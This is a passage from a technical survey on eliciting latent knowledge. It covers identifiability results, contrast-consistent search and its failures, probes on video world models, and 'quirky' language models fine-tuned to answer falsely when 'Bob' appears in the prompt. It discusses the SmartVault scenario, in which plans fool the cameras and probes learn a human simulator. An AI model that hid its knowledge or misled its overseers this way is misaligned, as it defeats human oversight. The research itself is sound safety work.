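A result from September 2026 doesn't need Gaussian variables. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, consider a joint-embedding model that also receives the agent's actions. In their world, each variable depends on some of the variables one step earlier, on the action, and on its own noise:

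s(t, i) = fᵢ(earlier variables that affect i, action, noiseᵢ)

Training rewards accurate prediction of the next encoding, and it also rewards encodings with high entropy, which discourages the encoder from throwing information away. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The map from states to observations is smooth and invertible, so the observation determines the state.
- The noise terms are independent of one another and of the earlier state and action.
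- For d variables there are at least 2d + 1 actions whose effects differ enough. For each action, take the first and second derivatives of the log-probability of each variable's next value, which gives 2d numbers. Subtracting the numbers for one reference action from those for the other 2d actions must give an invertible matrix.

At the optimum each coordinate of the encoding is then an invertible function of a single true variable:

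encoding = (r₁(s_π(1)), …, r_d(s_π(d)))

Here π is an unknown reordering and each r is an unknown, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of one variable. The actions make it possible to recover the variables, which the Gaussian assumption could not. If every action affected the variables in the same way, a mixture of two variables might fit the data as well as the variables themselves, but such mixtures no longer fit when different actions affect the variables differently.

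Liu and colleagues score recovery by matching each coordinate to one true variable and averaging the rank correlations. In synthetic worlds, the score rose from 0.857 with five different actions to 0.959 with fifty. It fell from 0.958 to 0.531 as they removed coordinates from the observation, hiding more of the state. Replacing the assumed Gaussian noise with two heavier-tailed kinds made little difference. In four visual control tasks, their method scored higher than two earlier ones, though the theorem's conditions are harder to verify there.

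A probe can score highly even when the representation mixes the state variables together. In one of these comparisons, on a task called OGB, a nonlinear readout from one of the earlier models recovered the state with an R² of 0.989, so nearly all the information was present, but the coordinate-by-coordinate score was only 0.485.

A model can also predict well without identifying which variable an action changed. *Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) runs a simulator twice from the same saved state, once with an action and once with a reference action, and trains on the difference. In a synthetic system with a separate group of numbers for each object, this training identified the object that the action had changed in 99.95% of cases. A version constrained only to let the action enter in one place chose an irrelevant variable every time. Resani and Shi do not claim to recover causal variables from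 pixels.

### Diamond height and camera angle

Take a world with two variables, the height of the diamond and the angle of the camera, each scaled so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. After an unknown rotation, by 30 degrees for example, the encoding is

first = 0.87 × height − 0.50 × angle
second = 0.50 × height + 0.87 × angle

A scene with the diamond at height 1 and the camera at angle 0 has the encoding (0.87, 0.50). A scene with the diamond at height 0 and the camera at angle −1.73 has the encoding (0.87, −1.50). The first number is the same in both, so it cannot tell anyone whether the diamond has risen or the camera has turned. The right combination is

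height = 0.87 × first + 0.50 × second

but the Gaussian cloud of encodings looks the same from every direction, so its shape gives no hint of these weights. Labels do. If the encoding is exact, two scenes with known heights are enough as long as their encodings are not proportional to each other, and a world with N variables takes N such scenes. Real encodings are inexact and take more.

After an unknown reordering, the encoding might be (some function of angle, some function of height). Each coordinate now depends on only one variable. If two scenes differ only in the height of the diamond, only one coordinate changes, so someone comparing them can identify that coordinate as height. A smooth invertible function of one variable either always rises or always falls, so this coordinate ranks scenes by height, possibly in reverse. Converting it to centimetres takes a few more measurements.

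The reordering also helps with scenes that nobody labelled. Suppose there is a third variable, the position of a screen, which is the same in every labelled scene. After a rotation, the labels cannot determine how much weight a probe should give to the screen's position, so the probe may go wrong once the screen moves. After a reordering, the person only has to pick the coordinate for height, and that coordinate still represents height wherever the screen is. This still requires the observation to determine the state, which it does not if the screen hides the diamond completely.

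A rotation can sometimes be undone without labels. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, start from an encoding that is correct up to a rotation and look at which parts of the observation each variable affects, called its "footprint". Suppose the height of the diamond changes 200 of an image's 10,000 pixels and the angle of the camera changes all of them. The true variables then have 10,200 connections to pixels. After a rotation that mixes them, each coordinate affects all 10,000 pixels, for a total of 20,000 connections. Searching for the rotation with the fewest connections therefore recovers the separate variables, up to reordering and sign. Zheng and colleagues prove that this works if no two variables have the same footprint and their effects do not cancel in special ways. One footprint may lie inside another, as in this example.

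Their practical method approximates this count. On encoders trained from rendered images, it did as well as a rotation fitted with labels, but they have not tested it on a physical robot. The method could not separate two variables that shared a footprint. That could happen in the vault, where the height of a real diamond and the height of a pictured one might affect exactly the same pixels.

These theorems reduce the need for labels but don't remove it. Assumptions about actions or footprints can replace the labels that would otherwise be needed to separate the variables, but a person still has to identify which coordinate represents "diamond height". The theorems hold only for a model that meets their assumptions and is trained nearly to the optimum. Trained world models often fall short of such guarantees when researchers measure them.

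### Natural latents and translation between models

The variables that generate the data need not match a person's concepts. A physical account of the vault may describe particles, so that "the diamond is in the room" is a fact about a vast number of them. Wentworth and Lorell (*Natural Latents*, 2025) compare two models, Alice's and Bob's, instead of comparing one model with the world. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever latent variable Bob uses. For elicitation, Alice's model would be the human's and Bob's would be the predictor's.

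The models share two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two regions of space or two periods of time. The conditions are:

a. Agreement. Both models give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂.

b. Mediation. In each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent variable Λ is known: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

c. Redundancy. Alice's latent variable can be worked out from either part alone: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

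A latent variable that satisfies mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. Measuring any moderately large portion of the gas reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed state of one portion provides almost no information about that of a distant one.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that, given agreement and mediation, Alice's guarantee holds if and only if her latent variable is also redundant. If it is redundant, X₁ and X₂ each determine it, and Bob's latent variable must determine anything they both determine because it mediates between them. Conversely, if the guarantee holds, it must hold even when Bob uses X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, since both satisfy mediation trivially. Alice's variable must then be a function of each, so it is redundant.

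If a human concept were a natural latent, a direct translator for it would exist for every predictor that satisfied the conditions, even one that reasoned about particles. The proof doesn't depend on language or labels. But it doesn't construct the translator or limit its length, so it doesn't rule out the counterexamples in which the direct translator is longer than the human simulator. Some pairs of observables also have no natural latent, and Wentworth and Lorell note that someone still has to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

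The SmartVault may fail the conditions in two ways. The predictor expects tampering that the human does not, so the two may disagree about the footage. The redundancy condition may also fail. Let X₁ and X₂ be the footage from two cameras. If a plan can fool both cameras, each recording shows whether a diamond appears to be there, but neither determines whether it is there.

The approximate version of the theorem allows small violations, but it measures them as averages. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with an unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The median of the first batch can nearly always be worked out from the second, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits, and the theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Now suppose the footage always shows a diamond and is false 1% of the time. The remaining uncertainty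 about whether the diamond is there is about 0.08 bits, which is also small, so Bob's latent variable could leave out exactly that 1% of cases and still satisfy the approximate guarantee.

### Recovering a model from choices or values

Some agents have no explicit world model whose latent state anyone could read. It may still be possible to reconstruct one from what they do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from an agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action for each goal and situation. They offer it goals that can be reached in either of two ways and record which it attempts. A robot that may either repair a machine or fetch an engineer reveals by its choice which it is more likely to manage. Many such choices yield an estimate of P, the probability that an action leads from one state to another. If the agent can pursue sequences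 of n goals and its success rate is at most a fraction δ below the best possible, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, this is 0.1. Nothing useful can be recovered from an agent that is only good at goals one step ahead. The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent fully observes and whose states are listed in advance.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent's Q-values, its estimates of the total future reward after taking an action in a state. For each goal, the value of an action is the average, over possible next states, of the reward there plus the discounted value of continuing. The rewards and values are known, so only the probabilities of the next states are unknown, and each goal gives one linear equation for them. A single goal may give too few equations to determine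 them. In a maze where only the exit gives a reward, two squares equally far from it have the same value, so the value of a move does not show which of them it leads to.

If every action has a fixed outcome and the number of states is finite, one goal with a sufficiently irregular reward is enough to recover the environment. If outcomes are random, Letcher and colleagues' guarantee of recovery for every such environment requires as many goals as states, though far fewer can be enough in practice. In a small grid world called FourRooms, one goal gave almost perfect recovery when moves were predictable, four when there was wind, and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

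They also trained a Reacher agent on four goals that rewarded only the arm's position. The model they extracted was accurate about the arm's velocity too, and new policies trained entirely inside it were nearly optimal at reaching target velocities. The agent's values therefore contained information about the world that none of its rewards depended on. But velocity was one of the state variables the agent received as input. Both methods recover how the given state variables change, without adding new ones. If a vault's states were camera frames, the methods could at most recover the probability of one frame following another, with no separate variable for a diamond behind a screen.

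## Contrast-consistent search and its dependence on statements

The theorems on recovering variables don't identify which variable is which, so a person has to do that using labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) to try to do without labels in language models. CCS searches a model's activations for a direction that obeys the rule that "yes" and "no" cannot both be right answers to a clear question. The search doesn't use the model's own answers, so it might work even when those answers are false.

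### From a question to a probe

For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", CCS goes through these steps:

1. Write the question twice, followed once by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻). One of the two texts is true, and nobody has to know which.
2. Give both texts to the model and record its activations, usually those at the end of the text in the last layer.
3. Do this for many questions. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" vectors from each "Yes" vector, and treat the "No" vectors in the same way. Without this step, the easiest difference to find would be the last word of the text.
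4. Fit a linear probe that turns each vector into a probability p that the text is true.
5. For each question, average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and give one answer if the result is above 0.5 and the other if it is below.
6. Decide which of the two answers is "Yes".

The probe in step 4 minimises the average of this loss over all pairs:

(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalises pairs of probabilities that do not sum to one. A probe could make this term zero by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the second term pushes one probability in each pair towards zero. If p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2, the first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. The average in step 5 is 0.85. A probe that gives both texts the same probability has a loss of at least 0.20, which it reaches when both probabilities are 0.4.

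A probe that gives 0.2 to the "Yes" text and 0.9 to the "No" text also has a loss of 0.05, but it gives the opposite answer. The loss therefore cannot settle step 6. Burns and colleagues settled it by scoring the probe both ways against the test questions' labels and keeping the higher accuracy. No probe can score below 50% under this rule, and random guesses on 400 balanced questions would average about 52%.

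They also sketch a way to do step 6 without labels. If the probe puts two statements at opposite ends, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement, and the end where the probe puts that statement is the false end. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang) used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised. This approach needs a model that can handle "and", and there is no equivalent way to join two camera frames.

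### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, which they turned into two-way choices about film reviews, topics, story endings and general knowledge. The zero-shot baseline compares the probabilities the model gives to the two answers, adjusted so that each answer is chosen half the time. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy and the baseline 67.2%. Logistic regression, a linear probe trained with labels, reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the baseline and the labelled probe.

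These averages leave out one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. On T0, CCS scored 77.6% and the baseline 90.5%. CCS also did about two points worse than the baseline on another model, RoBERTa. But its accuracy varied less across different wordings of the question, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, against 6.1 for the baseline.

The more relevant test for elicitation put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as a life expectancy of ten years in the United States. This lowered the baseline on one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA seems to encode correct answers that it doesn't output, but putting correct answers before the question had a similar effect, so the unusual text may have disrupted the model's outputs rather than led it to imitate falsehoods. CCS also lost its advantage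 when applied to a part of UnifiedQA closer to the output, where its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

### Any yes-or-no feature passes

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy it. Let h be any such feature, for example 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if not. Now take the probe with

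p(x⁺) = h, p(x⁻) = 1 − h

The two probabilities sum to one and one of them is zero, so the loss is zero, and the probe answers every question as h does. Ten yes-or-no questions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sets of answers, and for each set there is a probe that gives those answers with zero loss.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any such probe and any set of answers, there is a probe with the same loss that gives those answers. An answer is reversed by replacing each probability in the pair with one minus itself, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. This would lower the original loss from 0.05 to 0.02, because that loss is slightly biased toward low probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prove the theorem for a corrected loss without this bias.

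The theorems establish that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. If a model does not represent whether the number of letters is even, a linear probe cannot recover it. In practice, then, the danger comes from features that the model does represent, and Farquhar and colleagues tested several.

One experiment used film reviews as prompts for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, with "Banana" added to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search (CCS) in classifying reviews as positive or negative dropped to chance. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts with 100% accuracy.

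In a more realistic version, Farquhar and colleagues randomly inserted a character's opinion, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only be detecting whether the two sentiment words in the prompt match, rather than tracking an opinion.

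In another version, Alice gave no opinion on the text being judged, but earlier examples showed that she always answered wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer she would have given on texts about companies, while answering well on other topics.

### How a random word gets into the probe

The Banana result is puzzling at first, because both texts in a pair end with the same random word, and anything the two texts share should make no difference to a method that contrasts them. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, offer an explanation. A language model may represent a combination of two features as a separate direction in its activations. Suppose it has a direction for the combination of the random word and the proposed answer, with these values:

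| Random word | Proposed answer "positive" | Proposed answer "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | +1 | −1 |
| Shed | −1 | +1 |

The values are opposite within every pair, as the loss requires. Half of the "positive" texts have +1 and half have −1, so their average is zero and the subtraction in step 3 leaves the direction unchanged. A probe that uses this direction has a low loss, and its output indicates which word ended the prompt.

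Their repair, cluster normalisation, first groups the pairs by the average of each pair's two activation vectors. Each pair contains one true and one false text, so this average should contain no information about truth, but it does differ between Banana pairs and Shed pairs. The subtraction then takes place within each group. Every "positive" text in the Banana group has the value +1, so subtracting the group's average leaves zero and removes the distraction. The difference between true and false texts remains, because the group's "positive" texts include both.

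On Mistral-7B, this raised CCS accuracy from 0.53 to 0.77 with random words, and from 0.56 to 0.77 with Alice's stated opinion. Probes trained with labels reached 0.94 and 0.85, respectively. Laurito and colleagues also found that distractions generally had a weaker effect than Farquhar and colleagues reported, and they could not reproduce the result about companies on any of the three models they tried.

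Cluster normalisation does not help when the prompt changes whose knowledge the model represents. Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to judge claims about common misconceptions. CCS scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 with a prompt that presented the answers as those of a careful Professor Smith. With cluster normalisation, the scores were 0.65 and 0.76. If the probe were reading one fixed store of knowledge, the change of prompt should not have affected its score.

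The research organisation EleutherAI proposed another repair, VINC-S, after finding that the quality of CCS probes varied widely between runs, datasets and models. VINC-S favours probes whose outputs agree across paraphrases of a statement, and it can use labels if there are any. Stress tests published by Canavan and colleagues in 2026 suggest that reliability is still a problem for unsupervised elicitation more broadly.

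### The pairs do most of the work

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method on the same pairs. They subtracted one vector in each pair from the other and took the direction in which these differences vary most, known as the first principal component. This method reached 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. Emmons (2023) drew attention to this comparison in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*. He calculated from an earlier version of the results that two methods without the CCS loss achieved 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy.

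The reason is partly algebraic. Let X and Y be the scores of the two texts in a pair along some direction. After step 3 both have an average of zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence, and the last term is large when the scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. If one text in each pair scores +1 and the other −1, the variance is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and if both always have the same score, it is 0. The principal component therefore favours much the same directions as the CCS loss, without using probabilities.

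CCS depends mainly on being able to write two inputs that differ in little except which one is true. Such pairs help even when labels are available. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Their best probe for recovering the correct answers was a logistic regression on contrast pairs. Probing a model without language would not require the CCS loss, because principal components would work nearly as well, but it would still require the pairs.

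### The case for searching without labels

Burns and colleagues argue for unsupervised methods because, they say, people's labels are least reliable where a model knows more than they do. A system trained to win people's approval may also learn to exploit their mistakes. A method that doesn't rely on human judgments could keep working in both cases. The SmartVault's owner has the same problem with labels, since they cannot label the cases that matter most.

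Burns replied to the worry about other features by suggesting that a model may represent only a few things that behave like truth, such as its own view and the view of a typical person. Researchers could then find all of them and use other evidence to pick the right one. Three well-chosen yes-or-no checks would be enough to pick one of eight candidates. Farquhar and colleagues discuss this reply but expect many more candidates, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text.

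A world model trained only on vault footage is less likely to represent anyone's opinions, so this objection is weaker there. But the model probably still represents whether the picture shows a diamond, because it has to predict the picture. The features "the picture shows a diamond" and "there is a diamond" agree whenever nobody has tampered with the camera, so checks on ordinary cases cannot distinguish them, just as they cannot distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator.

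Burns and colleagues also mention a condition that matters more for a model without language. The model must be able to evaluate whether an input is true, and it must actually do so when it receives the input. When a language model reads "Are cats mammals? No", registering that the answer is wrong can help it predict the text that follows, because wrong answers make further wrong answers more likely. A video predictor receives only frames, which are not statements that can be true or false.

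### Looking for pairs in video

In each CCS pair, exactly one statement is true, the person who writes the pair need not know which, and the two statements are otherwise nearly the same. Several kinds of input could replace these pairs for a model that takes video and actions, but each lacks at least one of these useful properties.

Consider one video of a room with the diamond and another of a room without it. They show different situations, and neither is the negation of the other. The claim "the diamond is in the room" is true of one and false of the other, so a probe could learn from the pair in the usual way. However, someone first has to know that exactly one of the rooms contains the diamond. If people choose the pairs by watching the footage, they are labelling it. They will also pair a video that shows a diamond with one that doesn't, so the probe can reach a low loss by detecting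 whether a diamond is visible.

A simulator could start twice from the same saved state and carry out a different action each time, as in the training of Do-JEPA, which keeps everything else the same. But someone must know that one action removes the diamond and the other leaves it to use the two runs as a contrast pair for the diamond, and the SmartVault's owner does not know this.

Someone could attach a claim to each video by giving the model an extra input, with 1 meaning "there is a diamond" and 0 meaning "there is no diamond", and run every video with both values. Exactly one value would match the facts, and nobody would need to know which. But if the model has never received this input, nothing in its training connects it with diamonds. It would have to learn the connection from videos paired with the correct value, which are labelled examples.

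Some video models take a written description together with the frames. CCS can run unchanged on these models, because the pair can be the same video with "there is a diamond" and with "there is no diamond". The method then depends on language again, and on how people wrote the descriptions in the training data. If they described what they saw on screen, the model may learn to check whether a sentence fits the picture. If the model was built by attaching a language model to a finished video encoder, a probe on the language model may also miss information that the encoder holds but the language model does not use.

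### Mirrored frames

For some properties, changing the picture can replace negation. Mirroring a frame moves an object from left of centre to right of centre, and vice versa, so the claim "the object is left of centre" is true of exactly one of the two frames, unless the object is exactly in the middle. A researcher can make the mirror image without knowing where the object is, by reversing the order of the pixels in each row.

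In *Possible ways to expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision"*, Hänni, Laurito and colleagues similarly suggested using rotated pictures as contrast pairs to look for a sense of direction in an image classifier, and using sets of inputs related by a symmetry to look for a particle's momentum in a model of physics. They reported no experiments on these ideas. The analysis of mirrored frames below is also based on reasoning rather than experiment.

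Let u be the object's horizontal position, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and suppose a linear probe can read u from the latent state. One possible probe is

p(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(5u))

For an object at u = −0.4, the left-right probe gives a probability of 0.88. In the mirror image the object is at u = 0.4 and the probability is 0.12. The two sum to one, and the CCS loss is 0.12² ≈ 0.01. A probe that reads the object's height and gives a probability of 0.97 would give 0.97 again for the mirror image, because mirroring does not change height. Its loss is about 1.82. The search would therefore select the left-right probe over the height probe without using any labels.

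This works only if the encoder gives a frame and its mirror image different latent states. Some training methods are designed to make a network ignore such changes. *Large Vision Models can solve mental rotation problems* (2025) explains that a related task, a classic psychological test in which people decide whether two pictures show the same object rotated or an object and its mirror image, requires a faithful representation of the object's pose. If an encoder does not distinguish left from right, every probe gives both frames the same probability, and the loss cannot fall below 0.20.

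The subtraction in step 3 causes a new problem because it makes the probe compare the object with its average position instead of the centre of the frame. Suppose the object is usually on the left, with an average position of −0.3 in the original frames and so 0.3 in the mirrored ones. After the subtraction, an object at −0.1 in an original frame has the value 0.2 and counts as being on the right. Burns and colleagues avoided the equivalent problem by balancing the answers in their datasets, which required labels.

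Randomly choosing which frame of each pair goes into which group would bring both averages close to zero, so subtracting them would not remove consistent differences between original and mirrored frames. For example, if a robot arm is bolted to the right side of the table in every original frame, it is on the left in every mirrored one. A probe can then get a low loss by detecting whether a frame has been mirrored. Keeping original and mirrored frames in separate groups lets the subtraction remove this difference.

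Even with perfect normalisation, the theorem of Farquhar and colleagues applies, with frames in place of questions. Mirroring a frame also reverses whether the object's shadow falls to the left, whether the lamp stands on the left and whether the arm reaches to the left. It reverses mixed features too, such as "the object is on the left if the lamp is on, and on the right if it is off". Each of these features has a probe with a loss near zero, if the latent state represents it clearly enough. If the experiments on language models are a guide, the search will find the most prominent feature, which may well be the direction of a large moving arm rather than the position of a small block.

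### Combining several transformations

More than one transformation narrows the choice. Playing a clip backwards reverses the direction of movement but does not change where things are in its middle frame. Together with mirroring, this sorts the properties of that frame into four groups:

| Property at the middle frame | In the mirrored clip | In the clip played backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Object is left of centre | reverses | stays the same |
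| Object is moving left | reverses | reverses |
| Object is moving up | stays the same | reverses |
| Object is above centre | stays the same | stays the same |
| Picture shows a diamond | stays the same | stays the same |
| Room contains a diamond | stays the same | stays the same |

A search could require a probe to reverse under one transformation and stay the same under the other. That would separate horizontal position from horizontal movement, for instance, but not the block's position from the arm's. A person would have to look at a few frames to find out which object the probe was tracking and which end of its range meant left.

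For an action-conditioned model, the actions must be mirrored along with the frames, so that a command to move left becomes a command to move right. A robot with a single arm on one side may have no valid mirrored command. A clip played backwards can show a broken cup reassembling itself, which no action would produce. The latent state for such a clip may not mean much, because the training data contained nothing like it.

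What the method finds is also of limited use. A person or a simple program can see whether a block is on the left, so mirrored frames save labels that were already easy to get. Labels are scarce for facts that are not visible in the picture, but as the table shows, both transformations leave "picture shows a diamond" and "room contains a diamond" in the same group.

### The real diamond and the false picture

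To separate those two properties, the search would need a transformation that turns a room with a real diamond into a room with a convincing picture of one, and turns the second back into the first. No known operation on frames does this. If the false picture is perfect, the two frames are identical pixel for pixel, so an operation that turned one into the other would leave the frame unchanged. For a probe on a single-frame encoder, consistency would then require

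p + p = 1

for every frame, so p would always be 0.5. The transformation would have to change something earlier than the final frame, such as the plan or the footage of someone putting up the screen. Whoever designed it would have to know how a plan can fool the camera, and the owner lacks exactly that knowledge.

Another kind of consistency comes from how objects behave. A diamond cannot be in two places, so the probabilities that it is on the pedestal, elsewhere in the room or outside the building should sum to one. Hänni and colleagues make a similar proposal, to use sets of statements that cover every possibility. But the human simulator also passes this test, because a person who has watched the false picture may give probabilities that are consistent but wrong, such as 98% for the pedestal and 1% for each of the other places.

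A simulator can produce the missing pair. With the screen already in front of the camera, the experimenter saves the state, removes the diamond from one copy and lets both continue. The two videos look the same, and the rooms differ only in whether they contain the diamond. A model that receives only those videos has the same latent states for both, so it would need other evidence of the removal to distinguish them, such as earlier footage or the actions that caused it.

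With such evidence in the input, the pair can keep the rest of the scene fixed, which leaves fewer irrelevant differences for a probe to pick up. The pair had the same benefit for the language models that Mallen and colleagues trained. But the simulator has also recorded which room contains the diamond, so the experimenter has a label for each video and does not need an unsupervised search.

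## Probes and question-answering heads trained on labels

Once a simulator has recorded which room contains the diamond, training a probe on those labels is ordinary supervised learning, which works on a world model without adaptation. But the SmartVault's owner also needs the probe to be right about cases nobody could label, and researchers have tested whether probes generalize this way mainly on language models.

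### Fitting a probe

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, fitted probes to the encoder of V-JEPA 2 and to VideoMAE v2, an encoder that learns by reconstructing missing pixels. To find out whether the encoders represent the speed of a rolling ball, they took these steps:

1. Generate videos with a physics simulator that records the ball's velocity. They made 392, covering 8 directions, 7 speeds and 7 starting positions.
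2. Run each video through the encoder, keeping its weights fixed, and record the activations at every layer.
3. Average the activations over the patches (small blocks of space and time) into which the encoder divides the video, so that each video gives one vector h per layer.
4. Fit weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b comes close to the recorded speed.
5. Repeat the fit with different training settings and different splits of the videos, and score the probes on videos outside the training set.

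A common version of step 4 minimises

Σ (speed − w · h − b)² + λ × (sum of squared weights)

where λ penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to rely on accidents of the training videos. Direction needs a different target, because 359° and 1° are far apart as numbers but nearly the same direction. The probe therefore predicts the sine and cosine of the angle.

An even simpler probe for a yes-or-no property subtracts the average activation of the "no" examples from that of the "yes" examples and uses the difference as w. Suppose a latent state of two numbers averages (3, 1) with a diamond in the room and (1, 1) without one. Then w is (2, 0), and the average scores are 6 with a diamond and 2 without. A new state of (2.5, 4) scores 5, which is closer to the average with a diamond and so suggests that there is one.

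Researchers often grade such probes by AUROC, the probability that a random "yes" example gets a higher score than a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

### Controls

In the large version of V-JEPA 2, each activation vector has 1,024 entries. A weighted sum of these entries can match almost any list of 300 speeds exactly, even a random one, so a perfect fit on 300 training videos would not be evidence that the activations encode speed. Fitting the same probe to shuffled labels shows what score the procedure gives when the labels are unrelated to the videos. For a numerical property, that score should be an R² of about 0 or less on new videos. For a yes-or-no property, it depends on the mix of examples. If 90% of the videos contain a diamond, a probe can be right 90% of the time by always answering yes.

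Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows how much of a probe's score comes from training. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small world models on recordings of a robot arm with a force sensor in its wrist. The three networks below all receive camera images, the arm's pose and the force reading. The numbers are the R² of a linear probe for force, measured on tasks outside the training data.

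| Network | Force now | Force 0.4 seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Trained to predict its own later latent states | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Trained to predict later latent states, pose and force | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The R² for the current force was 0.88 after training, but 0.91 for the same network before training. The force reading is one of the network's inputs, and it can still be recovered after passing through random weights. Only the score for later force suggests that training added something.

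An equally simple probe on the raw input serves as a control, showing whether the network had to compute the property. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) applied this control to three video diffusion models, whose input is a compressed code of each video. A linear probe on the compressed code was 50% accurate, which is chance, at telling physically possible videos from impossible ones. A linear probe on the activations of WAN, the best model, averaged 81.3%.

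Training a powerful estimator on the raw input shows how much information about the fact the input contains. If the estimator fails as well as the probe, the input may not contain the fact, and the probe's low score is no evidence that the model missed something.

### Where the labels come from

A simulator records even what the camera can't capture, but its scenes may differ from those in which the model is used. Instruments such as the wrist sensor provide labels in the real world, but a plan that makes camera footage misleading might also make an instrument's readings misleading. The owner would therefore want instrument labels from recordings in which nothing could have interfered with the instrument.

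People can label almost any visible event without special equipment. *PerceptionLM* (2025), a project that trained an open model to answer questions about images and video, collected 2.8 million human labels for detailed video questions and captions. But people labeling from video can't detect a theft that leaves the picture unchanged.

Some labels come from how the video was made. IntPhys, a benchmark that Joseph and colleagues and Esmati and colleagues both use, contains matched pairs of possible and impossible videos. In an impossible video, an object may vanish, turn from a cube into a cone, or suddenly reverse its path. The makers know which videos are impossible, but most viewers would too, so a probe that only imitated a viewer's judgement would also do well on IntPhys.

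### Quirky language models

In 2023 Mallen and colleagues designed "quirky" language models to test how well probes work outside the labelled cases. They made 96 of these models by fine-tuning eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. Each quirky model learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contains "Bob". In the addition questions, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it rejects 34 + 25 = 59 and accepts 34 + 25 = 69.

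Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, where the model's output is untruthful. Easy questions are the easiest quarter of each dataset, and hard questions are the hardest quarter. For addition, difficulty depends on the size of the smaller number.

Two different probes could fit the training labels, one that reads the correct answer and one that reads what the model is about to output. They give the same answers to all of Alice's questions but different answers to Bob's, much as the direct translator and the human simulator agree until someone tampers with the camera.

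The probes mostly found the correct answer. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers had an AUROC of 0.53 when scored against the truth, and a probe trained and tested on Alice's questions had 0.87. The best of the seven methods, logistic regression on contrast pairs, reached 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, which closed about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the name changed but the difficulty did not, the best method closed 89% of the gap.

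Probes on middle layers tended to keep predicting the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose advantage over guessing was at least 95% of the best layer's. For example, if the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, which is 0.40 above the 0.50 expected from guessing, the rule selects the earliest layer with an AUROC of at least 0.88. The rule requires only questions of the kind the probe was trained on, so someone could apply it without labels for the difficult cases.

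Contrast-consistent search (CCS) closed 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions, but 15% when it used all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. The main attraction of CCS is that it can use unlabelled questions, but adding the harder ones made its results worse.

The results also depended on how the experimenters set up the models. Mallen and colleagues made most of their models by training a small set of added weights. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best method's share of the gap fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. On Mistral 7B, more varied question wording reduced CCS's share from 67% to about zero, but reduced the best supervised method's share only from 87% to 83%.

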